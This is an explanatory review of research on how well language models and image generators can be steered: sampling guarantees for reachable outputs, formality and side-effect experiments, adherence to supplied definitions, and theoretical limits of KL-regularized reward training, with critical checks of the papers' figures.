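The bound depends on N because each conversation falls into only one bin. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 180 conversations.

The bound holds for any distribution of outcomes, so it often requires more conversations than necessary. Cheng and colleagues checked this on the open model Gemma3-4B. They used 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the true distribution and ran their procedure 200 times at each of several sample sizes. At a tolerated error of 0.05, the bound required 104 conversations, but about 40 were enough.

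### From one starting text to nearly all of them

A chatbot has to work after many different starting texts. The second procedure draws k starting texts at random, estimates the reachable set of each one, and keeps only the bins that appear in all k estimates. It aims to estimate the α-controllable set, which contains the bins reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of all starting texts. With α = 0.1, a bin belongs to the set if it is reachable from at least 90% of starting texts.

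Suppose that fewer than 90% of openings can reach some bin. If the individual estimates are right, the bin survives k random openings with a probability below 0.9^k, which is 0.0025 for k = 57. To turn this into a guarantee, the experimenter sets a tolerance ε for the total weight of wrongly kept bins, and an accepted probability δ_C of exceeding it. By Markov's inequality, the probability of exceeding ε is at most (1 − α)^k / ε. The second bound follows:

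k ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, this gives 57 starting texts. At 180 conversations each, the whole estimate takes 10,260.

The guarantee also requires all 57 individual estimates to be right, so the overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ)^k, where δ is the error tolerated for each starting text. With δ = 0.001, it is 0.95 × 0.999^57, or about 90%. Using the conventional 0.05 for δ would require only 104 conversations per starting text, but the overall confidence would fall to about 5%, because 0.95^57 is about 0.054. The toolkit avoids this by searching for the combination of δ and δ_C that reaches a chosen overall confidence with the fewest conversations.

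The guarantee covers only the mistake of keeping a bin that too few openings can reach. When α is above zero, the estimate can also drop a bin that belongs in the true set, because a single failing opening removes it. Cheng and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the estimate always contains the true set. For example, a bin that 95% of openings can reach belongs to the 0.1-controllable set by definition, yet it survives 57 random openings only about 5% of the time. Full coverage in this test is therefore much stronger evidence for controllability than a gap is against it.

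In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), one of whom also worked on the earlier method, call the strict intersection "brittle" and instead keep every value that at least a share 1 − α of the sampled openings reach. This removes most of the bias, but they still use the old formula for the number of openings, and the proof of that formula relies on the strict rule. With 57 sampled openings, a bin that 89% of all openings can reach would pass the new test about 39% of the time, compared with 0.1% under the old one.

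### Formality in three small models

The main experiment used three open models with three to four billion weights each, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the opening texts, which had nothing to do with formality. In each conversation, the model was asked for a story with a level of formality drawn at random from the whole scale. If the story missed that level, the model received an automatic correction with the requested level, the measured level and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The software always picked the most probable token, so the same opening and request always led to the same conversation. To reach 95% overall confidence, the test used 204 conversations from each of 61 openings, or 12,444 per model and prompt type.

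Without examples in the prompt, no model covered the whole formality scale within five turns, although the controllable range grew from turn to turn. All three models leaned towards formal text. Cheng and colleagues then added five sample texts to the request, labelled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formal. By the fifth turn, Qwen and Gemma covered the entire scale, while SmolLM3 covered 57% of it. One turn with examples achieved more than five turns of corrections without them for Qwen and Gemma, but less for SmolLM3.

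The corrections often failed to bring the conversation closer to the target. Even with both numbers available, the scores in many conversations overshot the request instead of settling near it. This was most visible for Qwen and Gemma with examples, the two cases with full coverage.

Full coverage is also less impressive than it sounds. The "stories" among the samples are single sentences, and in the three conversations that Cheng and colleagues print, Qwen usually took the nearest sample and changed a few words. Asked for 25.65%, it turned the 25% sample, "Wow I'm so tired", into a remark about being tired of the weather, which scored 12%. After one correction, it produced a sentence about the rain that scored 25%. Asked for 96.31%, it produced minor variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", and the scores stayed above 99%.

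Each score covers the part of the scale within 0.1 on either side, so a model that only copied the five samples would already cover 80% of the scale if the scorer agrees with the labels. The test measures only the formality score, so a teacher who wants an actual story of medium formality learns little from it.

A model can also cover the whole scale and still be poorly calibrated. Gemma and Qwen both covered it, but Qwen followed the requested number more closely, with a median error of 0.09. With a poorly calibrated model, the teacher might have to ask for 70% to get 50%, and would have to find this out by trial.

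### Larger models and other properties

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better. Cheng and colleagues tested five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on formality without examples. Coverage rose with each increase in size, but calibration improved mostly between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, then levelled off. The largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average.

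A model that picked a level at random would miss by 1/3 on average, the average distance between two random points on the scale. A model that always wrote at 0.5 would miss by 0.25 on average, the same as the 14-billion-weight model. The larger Qwen models did respond to the request, since their output correlated with it, but their average error was almost no lower than if they had always written at 0.5.

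The same three models also had to produce sentences with a given average word length from 2 to 10 letters, strings of 1 to 10 characters, and even or odd numbers. The table gives the share of values that were controllable after five turns with examples. The first figure is for always picking the most probable token, and the second is for picking tokens at random according to their probabilities.

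| Property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.57 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Average word length | 0.18 / 0.51 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| String length | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Even or odd number | 0.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 |

Qwen scored low on word length because it tended to produce stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox, whatever length the user had asked for.

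SmolLM3 scored zero on even and odd numbers mostly because the intersection is strict. The model gave the right kind of number in the great majority of cases, but at least one opening failed to produce an even number and at least one failed to produce an odd one, so both values dropped out. The task has only two possible requests, and the test used two conversations per opening. That is enough when replies are fixed, because one conversation for each request covers every possibility. Cheng and colleagues report the same sample sizes for random replies, where the first bound would require well over a hundred. The perfect scores in the second column therefore don't carry the stated guarantee.

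Image generators showed the gap between coverage and calibration most clearly. Two of the four generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user could eventually get any saturation from them but could not control it through the request. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, FLUX-s did best, with a correlation above 0.9 and a typical error of 3.5 objects. All four generators had trouble placing an object in a requested part of the picture and tended to put it in the centre.

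These results would have been hard to guess in advance. Cheng and colleagues find it striking that a model's performance on one task did not predict its performance on another. Gemma was the best of the three at word length and covered the whole formality scale, but fell short on even and odd numbers, which most people would expect to be the easiest task. Larger models did better within one family, but size gives at most a rough ranking. Someone who wants to know whether a small model can handle a particular request has to test it on that request.

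### What a gap in the estimate means

A value can be missing from the estimate even though the model can produce it. This is the case for formality, where Cheng and colleagues checked that some input reaches the values they requested. "Unreachable" here means improbable under the inputs that the experimenter chose, which all used one fixed wording with a number in it. A user can word the request differently, for example by asking for a story in the style of a court summons.

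Even for that fixed wording, a gap can appear where some requests work. Suppose that from every opening, 1% of requests lead to a formality close to some level. With 204 conversations per opening, the chance of seeing at least one such request is 87% for a single opening but only about 0.02% for all 61, so the level almost certainly ends up outside the controllable set. Yet when the software always picks the most probable token, a user who has found a successful request can repeat it and get the same story every time.

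The choice of threshold matters for the same reason. If a model gives 60% of its stories the same formality and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine bins, each of those bins receives 4.4%. All nine fall below a threshold of 5%, so sampling is not guaranteed to find any of them.

The later overview by Amo Alonso and Pavone claims more than this evidence supports. It describes Gemma's result without examples as certified, and says that "no admissible sequence of interventions" can push the output into the missing region. But the original procedure counts a level as missing if even one opening fails to reach it, so the region may include levels that 60 of the 61 openings reached. Even if every opening failed to reach a level, the sample shows only that successful requests are rare.

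They also propose such estimates as a basis for regulation. They say a certificate of this kind has an advantage over an ordinary benchmark because it holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". But the original paper warns that the guarantees apply only to the chosen inputs, starting texts and scoring function, and don't transfer to others. The confusion may come from the term "distribution-free", which both papers use. It means that the proof works for any distribution of outcomes, but the estimate still describes the distribution the experimenter sampled.

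The difference matters most for safety, where developers usually want to show that something can't happen. Cheng and colleagues sketch a test of which toxicity scores a model can reach, with eight bins, a threshold of 0.001 and a tolerated error of 0.05. Their formula gives a sample size of 5,073 conversations, although the paper prints 2,204. If such a test produced no toxic replies, the developer could conclude that they are rare for users whose requests resemble those in the test. A toxic reply that appears in one conversation in two thousand would still be below the threshold. Someone trying to provoke toxic text would also choose requests deliberately, and a random sample of ordinary requests would hardly ever include prompts like those Bhargava and colleagues found with their search program.

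Finding a gap is still useful to a developer who has already chosen a form of request. If an app has a formality slider that fills in a fixed sentence, the sampled inputs are exactly the ones its users will send, and a missing level means the slider will seldom or never produce it for at least some users. The test also records every conversation, so the developer can see which settings produced which levels of formality, but not why the others failed.

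### What it costs to test more than one property

The teacher also cares about length and vocabulary, and a model might reach each of her targets separately but not together. The method can in principle account for this by sorting texts into combinations of bins, but with ten bins per property, two properties make 100 combinations and three make 1,000.

The threshold has to shrink at the same time, because at most 20 bins can each receive 5% of the outcomes. In the worked example, p was half of an equal share. If it stays at half and the other settings do not change, two properties need about 131,000 conversations and three need about 1.6 million. Cheng and colleagues point out that related properties fill fewer of the combinations, since long words also tend to make a text more formal. For cases that still need too many conversations, they recommend coarser divisions, such as safe and unsafe.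 Divisions that coarse would be little use for measuring the kind of side effects Chang and colleagues studied.

Cost probably also explains part of the choice of models. *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task*, a news report in The Decoder, notes that the largest language model had 14 billion weights and that the study left out far more widely used systems such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The method would work on them unchanged because it needs only their replies. The upward trend within the Qwen family suggests that they would cover more of the scale, but because calibration levelled off, it is unclear whether they would deliver the formality the user asked for.

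## Testing whether models do what they are asked

Cheng and colleagues drew their requests at random and corrected the model with a fixed formula. A person with a goal chooses her own words, looks at the result and tries again. She may do better than the formula, or she may never find a request that works. Several studies have measured how close people and test programs get to what they want. They repeatedly found that the model can produce something close to the target, but the request doesn't get it to do so.

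### What a model can produce and what a user can get

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate two reasons for a disappointing result. Let r(x) be the value of an output x to a particular user, and let h be the output she ends up with after a few attempts. Then

r(h) = max r(x) − [max r(x) − r(h)]

where both maxima run over everything the model can produce. The first term is the value of the best output the model has to offer her, which measures producibility. The bracket is what she loses by not getting that output, which measures steerability. If the best story a model can write is worth 9 points to the teacher and she ends up with one worth 5, poor steering has cost her 4. A new model whose best story is worth 10 does nothing for her if she still ends up with a 5.

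Nobody knows how closely a model's best possible output would match a real user's goal. Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by using one of the model's own outputs as the goal. They sample an output, show it to a person and ask her to make the model produce it again. The model can certainly produce a perfect match, so any shortfall comes from steering.

For text, the goals were news headlines that a model had rewritten in a particular style and tone. Participants saw the original and rewritten headlines and had five attempts to prompt a model to turn the first into the second. Their prompts could use words from the original but not from the goal, which stopped them from dictating it. Other people rated the results. The test covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

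Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the headlines, and no model did much better than the rest. More attempts did not help, as raters judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, no better than chance. Participants made a little progress with ten image generators, where their fifth picture beat their first in 62% of comparisons.

A user can fail because she describes the goal badly or because the model doesn't follow a good description. To separate these causes, Vafa and colleagues asked raters whether a participant's prompt better described the goal picture or the picture the model generated from that prompt. Raters chose the goal picture 54% of the time. If the models followed prompts closely, raters should usually have chosen the generated picture, so the models cause much of the failure.

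Another check measured how much participants learned from seeing their results. GPT-4o wrote variations on a participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts as the participants, its best variation achieved 52% of the improvement they achieved with their best attempt. With twenty variations, it achieved 87%. About half of the improvement that looks like skilful revision is therefore what anyone would get by trying several versions and keeping the best.

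Participants had to get the model to produce one exact headline without using the headline's words, so the 17% does not estimate how often ordinary requests succeed. A teacher asking for a story can name any word she wants in it, and thousands of different stories would satisfy her. The result does show that a model's ability to write something is poor evidence that a user can get the model to write it.

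People did better when they could choose between pictures instead of describing what they wanted. An image generator turns random noise and a text prompt, both represented as numbers, into a picture. Vafa and colleagues wrote software that makes small changes to these numbers and shows the user two new pictures. The user picks one of them or keeps the current picture. The researchers used reinforcement learning to set the size of the changes based on the round and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. They trained the system with simulated users who always picked the picture closest to the goal.

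In a study with 500 people and the small generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, similarity to the goal rose by 0.053 between the first and last picture with this approach, compared with 0.025 when people revised text prompts. For abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words, the gains were 0.072 and 0.029, respectively. The generator's weights did not change, so at least part of the original shortfall came from having to steer with words. It is unclear whether the approach would work as well for text, because comparing two stories takes much longer than comparing two pictures.

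Steerability is easy to inflate when it is measured on its own. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image generator to a handful of random seeds, users got closer to their goals, but the generator could no longer reproduce pictures made by other models as closely.

### Measuring what else changes

A single rating can't show what went wrong with an output. Chang and colleagues, who treat a text as a point and a request as an arrow, use four coordinates: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the rewrite ẑ with the original text z₀ and the target z* through three measures:

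- Steering error is the distance between ẑ and z*.
- Miscalibration is the part of that error along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move.
- The side-effect score, which the paper calls orthogonality, is the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the length of the actual move.

Suppose a story has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The teacher asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality, but the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. It is 0.1 too easy and 0.3 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested increase of 0.4, or 0.25. The side-effect score is the unrequested 0.3 change in formality divided by the total distance moved, √(0.3² + 0.3²) or about 0.42, which gives about 0.71.

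The side-effect score depends only on the angle between the requested move and the actual one. It is 0 if the text moves in the requested direction, 0.71 if it moves 45 degrees off, and 1 if it moves at right angles to the request. A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1.

The main test used 64 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television synopses, with 32 requests per text. Each request concerned three of the four properties, for example "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", with "slightly" or "much" added for small or large changes. Picking random levels for each property would give a steering error of 0.770. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median error, at 0.429, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 0.452.

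Larger models were better at changing the text by the requested amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved with size. The lowest median side effect for any model was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, which means that a typical rewrite moved in a direction about 45 degrees from the requested one. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

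The score of 0.718 combines unrequested changes, which the teacher would call side effects, with uneven delivery of the changes she requested. If she asks for changes to three properties and the model makes one in full and the others halfway, the text leaves the requested line even if nothing else changes.

Requests that mention reading difficulty but not formality give cleaner evidence. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too, as difficult texts often are. The formulas they used to measure the two do not make this inevitable. Reading difficulty depends on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Formality depends on parts of speech: nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. A text made of short sentences full of short nouns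 can therefore be both formal and easy to read.

Requests that went against this correlation were harder to satisfy. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when the two properties had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test also did worse on opposite-direction requests. The teacher can therefore roughly predict, before she types anything, that a formal story in easy language will probably take more work than one in difficult language. The comparison covers only one pair of properties, though.

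### Better prompts, more attempts and reward training

Rewording the request did more to correct the amount of change than to reduce side effects. Chang and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, some with specific advice such as using fewer contractions. Adding advice and removing the instruction to change nothing else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Including that instruction reduced side effects somewhat under some prompts, but they stayed severe under all of them.

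Repeated attempts worked better. When a program generated four rewrites with the same small model and kept the one with the lowest error, the median error fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's result from a single attempt. The side-effect score fell to 0.673. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did so on a single request. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of the number, up to 128, lowered the median error by only 0.031 or less. The method also needs a program that can score every attempt.

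Chang and colleagues tested reward training on the same model in an easier setting, where the model had to change only reading difficulty or only formality for each request. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests about texts outside the training data.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
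| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The paper describes the trained model as rivalling the best of 128 attempts by the original model, but the trained model's error was little more than half that of the best attempt. Training may still have added nothing new, because the original model might already have been able to produce equally good rewrites, but too rarely for one to appear in 128 attempts.

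The low side-effect score before training is misleading because the original model's average miss was almost as large as the requested change, and it returned 13% of the texts word for word. Training ended the copying, so the slightly higher score afterwards comes from a model that edits much more. When the reward counted only one kind of error, the other kind got worse.

Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly removed the difference in side effects between requests that go with the correlation and requests that go against it. The gap shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, but mostly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on the easier requests, which go with the correlation. On the harder requests, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

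In one of the paper's examples, the trained model was asked to make a news article less formal. It replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and scattered adverbs and interjections through the text, which count as informal under the formality formula. The additions lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. A teacher would probably agree that the new version is less formal, but might not find it harder to read.

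### When a request conflicts with what the model has learned

People disagree more about what counts as "toxic" than about length. A game company might include any abuse between players, while a researcher might include only attacks on ethnic or religious groups. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tests whether a model applies the definition it is given or the one it learned in training.

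Casanova and colleagues had nine models, with between 7 and 671 billion weights, label texts from five collections of tweets, game chat, news comments and forum posts. Each collection has its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text, and human labels for comparison. The models first labelled the texts given only the name of the category, then again given the collection's definition, four labelled examples, or both. In further runs, the researchers replaced the definition with one from a different collection. Each time, the model also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

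The models did respond to the definition in the prompt. With narrow definitions, which count only attacks on someone's identity, the share of texts labelled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low, and with the broadest definitions it was 9 to 13 points too high. Average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 whichever definition was used, so it can't be used to detect a wrong one.

Yet the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. It changed 11.3% of the labels, and with two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one. For every 1,000 texts, the models initially mislabelled 197. The definition changed 113 labels and left 17 fewer errors, so it must have corrected about 65 errors, roughly a third of the initial total, and created about 48 new ones.

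The paper's headline figure is that additional instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of initial errors. This isn't a clean measure of what better prompts can do, because it pools all the later prompts, and at least half of those contained a deliberately mismatched definition. In a smaller test on irony and on telling opinion from fact, labelled examples alone corrected 45% of errors.

Confident errors were the hardest to correct. Later prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors a model had made with a stated confidence between 60 and 70, but 20.8% of those above 90. Casanova and colleagues also tried to correct six of the models over several turns, first showing examples, then adding the right definition, and finally asking the model to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the confident ones. A single prompt had corrected more, perhaps because the longer exchange included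 the model's earlier answers and the model stayed consistent with them.

Size did not predict which models would be easy to correct. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, had 44.2% of its errors corrected, while Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, had 27.8%. Mistral Small was also easy to mislead, since one mismatched definition turned 21% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

Some of the persistent errors may not be mistakes by the models. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model and a human label can also disagree because the written definition doesn't settle the case or because the label is doubtful. A model that applied the definition properly would then look confidently wrong, and no prompt ought to change its answer. Casanova and colleagues' experiments cannot show how many errors are of this kind.

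Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, took categories from political science, such as types of protest, and swapped their definitions, so that the label "rally" might come with the definition of a march. Mistral 7B followed the new definitions for 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset. It used the original meanings for 21% to 56%, and most of its remaining answers matched neither.

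Fine-tuning on labelled texts increased use of the original meanings by 5 to 29 percentage points across two models and three datasets, but did not reliably improve adherence to the swapped definitions. This is unsurprising because the training labels used the original meanings, but it shows that a fine-tuned model can become more accurate without relying more on the written rules. Adherence rose substantially when Mishra and colleagues added examples to the prompt with labels that matched the swapped definitions. So the models could apply the new meanings more often than they did when given the definitions alone.

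Much the same happens with roles. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told Qwen 2.5 14B to answer school mathematics problems as a weak student would. It still got 91% right, almost the same as when they told it to be a strong student. They then strengthened the instruction's effect. For each token, they computed the model's scores for the possible next tokens twice, once with the role instruction (s) and once with an ordinary assistant instruction (d), and picked the next token using s + α(s − d). With α = 2, accuracy in the weak role fell to 11%.

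The original instruction had therefore pushed the model in the right direction, but not far enough. The amplification also lowered the strong student's score from 92.5% to 75.5%. It requires access to the scores of individual tokens, which many commercial services do not provide. A model that gets 89% of the answers wrong may still not make the mistakes a real pupil would make.

### Forecasting accuracy from a model's own definition

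If a model tends to keep using its own definition of a category, a developer could check in advance how close that definition is to hers. Casanova and colleagues ask each model to describe the category in its own words. They use separate programs to convert this description and the official definition into vectors, and measure definition fit by the similarity between the vectors. This needs no labelled texts, so a developer can calculate it before the model labels anything.

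The researchers compared definition fit with accuracy for 54 combinations of nine models and six collections, using runs where the prompt gave only the category's name. The plain correlation was 0.74, but much of that was because some collections are harder than others for every model. With the differences between collections removed, it was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts had no positive relation to accuracy.

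A correlation of 0.41 means that definition fit accounts for about 17% (0.41²) of the variation in accuracy among models on the same collection. A developer who uses definition fit to predict a model's accuracy will typically have an error only 9% smaller than if they guessed the collection's average accuracy every time.

It is more useful for choosing between two models. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, the model with the better fit will be the more accurate one about 63% of the time (55% and 71% at the ends of the confidence interval), compared with 50% by chance. That is enough to decide which model to try first, but the model still needs to be tested.

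Definition fit measures how far a model already agrees with the developer, not how easily she can change its answers, so a model with a poor fit might still follow her definition well. It also does not predict which texts a model will get wrong, or whether a better prompt will correct those errors.

Even 0.41 may be somewhat too high, because Casanova and colleagues tried other versions of the measure and report the one that correlated most strongly with performance. Their confidence interval matches the formula for 54 independent observations, although each model appears six times. In the smaller test on irony and opinion, the correlation was 0.34 over 18 combinations, too few to rule out the absence of a correlation. A stronger test would be to publish forecasts for new models and new definitions before measuring their accuracy.

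### How far the results apply to newer models

The newest models tested by Vafa and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Casanova and colleagues date from the first half of 2025, and many of the others are older or small. The exact figures from these studies are therefore not a reliable guide to the best models of late 2026.

Models probably fail less often than they used to at following instructions that go against their training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with what models learn in fine-tuning, such as writing code without comments or giving deliberately wrong answers. On its English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% and GPT-5 scored 74%, both at high reasoning effort, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 30% without reasoning. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since the largest Qwen3 model scored 54% with it and 40% without. Models differed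 even more on single tasks. When asked for wrong answers, o3-mini complied 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 never did. An instruction that one model cannot follow may therefore be one that another model of about the same age can.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning far less often than instructions about their answers, so the improvement does not extend to everything a model writes.

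There is less reason to expect progress on precision and side effects. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering gets steadily worse as the requested behaviour becomes more specific. In Chang and colleagues' rewriting test, larger and newer models came closer to the requested amounts, but side effects barely changed. The trend covers models only up to early 2025, so it is weak evidence about models released more than a year later. The test would be easy to run on a current model because it needs only the model's rewrites and four formulas.

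## Calculating how much reward training can gain before it starts

Chang and colleagues had to run their reward training to find out how much it would improve a model's rewriting. For the standard form of reward training, a developer can calculate the best possible result beforehand, using only the base model's outputs and their scores. This limit depends heavily on how often the base model already shows the behaviour.

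### The objective and its solution

If training maximised only the average reward, the ideal result would be a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. A teacher who rewarded closeness to medium formality would get the same story every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model and maximise

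average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

For a given prompt, π₀ is the base model's distribution over outputs and π is the trained model's. λ is the penalty per nat of KL divergence, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A large λ keeps the trained model close to the base model.

To find the best π, write the objective as a sum over outputs y with rewards r(y):

Σ π(y) [r(y) − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

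Because r(y) equals λ log(exp(r(y)/λ)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)))

The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) do not add up to one, but dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

The objective then becomes λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*). Its first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π = π* maximizes the objective. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof.

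Ideal training therefore multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. The result is called a tilted distribution. Dymetman (2026) writes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret this calculation as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

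### Rare behaviours and impossible ones

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes training with a KL penalty as reweighting responses that the base model already supports, without adding others. Reweighting multiplies each response's probability by a factor, so a response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

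However, probabilities of exactly zero are rare, because most models give every possible text some chance of appearing. Zeros appear mainly when the software that picks tokens discards unlikely ones before choosing. In practice, the limit is that many correct outputs are too rare to turn up in any realistic number of attempts, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*.

The effect of rarity is easiest to see with a reward of 1 for the target behaviour and 0 for everything else. If the base model shows the behaviour with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and ideal training multiplies them by exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148.

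| Base rate | Best rate at λ = 0.2 | Best rate at λ = 0.1 | KL divergence needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | 3.8 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | 5.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 12.1 nats |

Wu and colleagues prove that no other method can reach a given rate, such as 90%, with a smaller divergence than tilting. Making a behaviour certain takes a divergence of log(1/p) nats, where p is its base rate. That is 4.6 nats for a base rate of 1% and 13.8 for one in a million, so the second behaviour is ten thousand times rarer but needs only three times the divergence.

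The formula also predicts what the successful outputs will look like. It multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, so the mix among them does not change. If nine in ten of the base model's medium-formality stories are about the weather, nine in ten of the trained model's will be too. A reward for formality alone can therefore also increase anything that tends to accompany formality in the base model's texts.

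Real training can fall well short of this ideal because the model learns only from the attempts it samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a film quotation and rewarded only outputs that contained it. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, although the formula at λ = 0.2 would allow a rate of 43%. Because the models differed in size, the experiment does not establish a threshold between those two starting rates.

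Clay and colleagues found that rewards with partial credit for near misses can teach behaviours with a negligible base rate. Partial credit gives training something to reward along the way, but it doesn't reduce the divergence that the final behaviour requires.

A developer who wants to know whether reward training will work should look first at the base model's success rate. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that later training can succeed if and only if the pretrained model already gives enough probability to good responses. The usual measure of pretraining progress, how well the model predicts text, can be a poor guide to whether later training will succeed.

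### An exact formula for the gain

Most rewards are graded scores, for which a single success rate is not enough. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, derive the best possible gain in average reward for any scoring function. They start by solving the tilting formula for the reward:

r(y) = λ log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + λ log Z

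Averaging this over the ideally trained model's outputs gives the reward after training, λ KL(π* ‖ π₀) + λ log Z. Averaging it over the base model's outputs gives the reward before training, −λ KL(π₀ ‖ π*) + λ log Z. The difference between the two is

gain = λ × [KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. For the behaviour that rises from 1% to 60% at λ = 0.2, the two divergences are 2.09 and 0.86. Multiplying their sum, 2.95, by 0.2 gives 0.59, which matches the rise from 0.01 to 0.60.

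Earlier researchers had noticed that the gain tends to grow with the square root of the KL divergence, and a later proof showed that, under an assumption about the rewards, a rule of this form gives an upper limit. The new formula needs no such assumption. It reduces to the square-root rule when the base model's rewards follow a bell curve, which pass-or-fail rewards do not. Under that rule, doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

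The Jeffreys formula cannot serve as a forecast on its own because it refers to the ideally trained model, which nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

gain = Cov(r, exp(r/λ) / Z)

The covariance uses only the base model's outputs, and Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over them. Ideal training multiplies an output's probability by the second quantity, exp(r/λ)/Z. In the example, this factor is 60 for a success and 0.4 for a failure. Successes made up 1% of the base model's outputs, so they make up 0.01 × 60 = 60% after training, and the gain is again 0.59.

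### Estimating the limit from samples

To estimate the gain, a developer generates n outputs for a prompt and scores each one to get its reward, r. The developer then computes the average reward twice, once with equal weights and once with each output weighted by exp(r/λ). The estimate is the second average minus the first.

Suppose ten of a thousand stories have medium formality. At λ = 0.2, their total weight is 10 × 148.4 = 1,484, compared with 990 for the other stories, so the forecast rate is 60%. A model with a true rate of 1% could easily produce seven or thirteen such stories by chance, which would change the forecast to 51% or 66%. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise.

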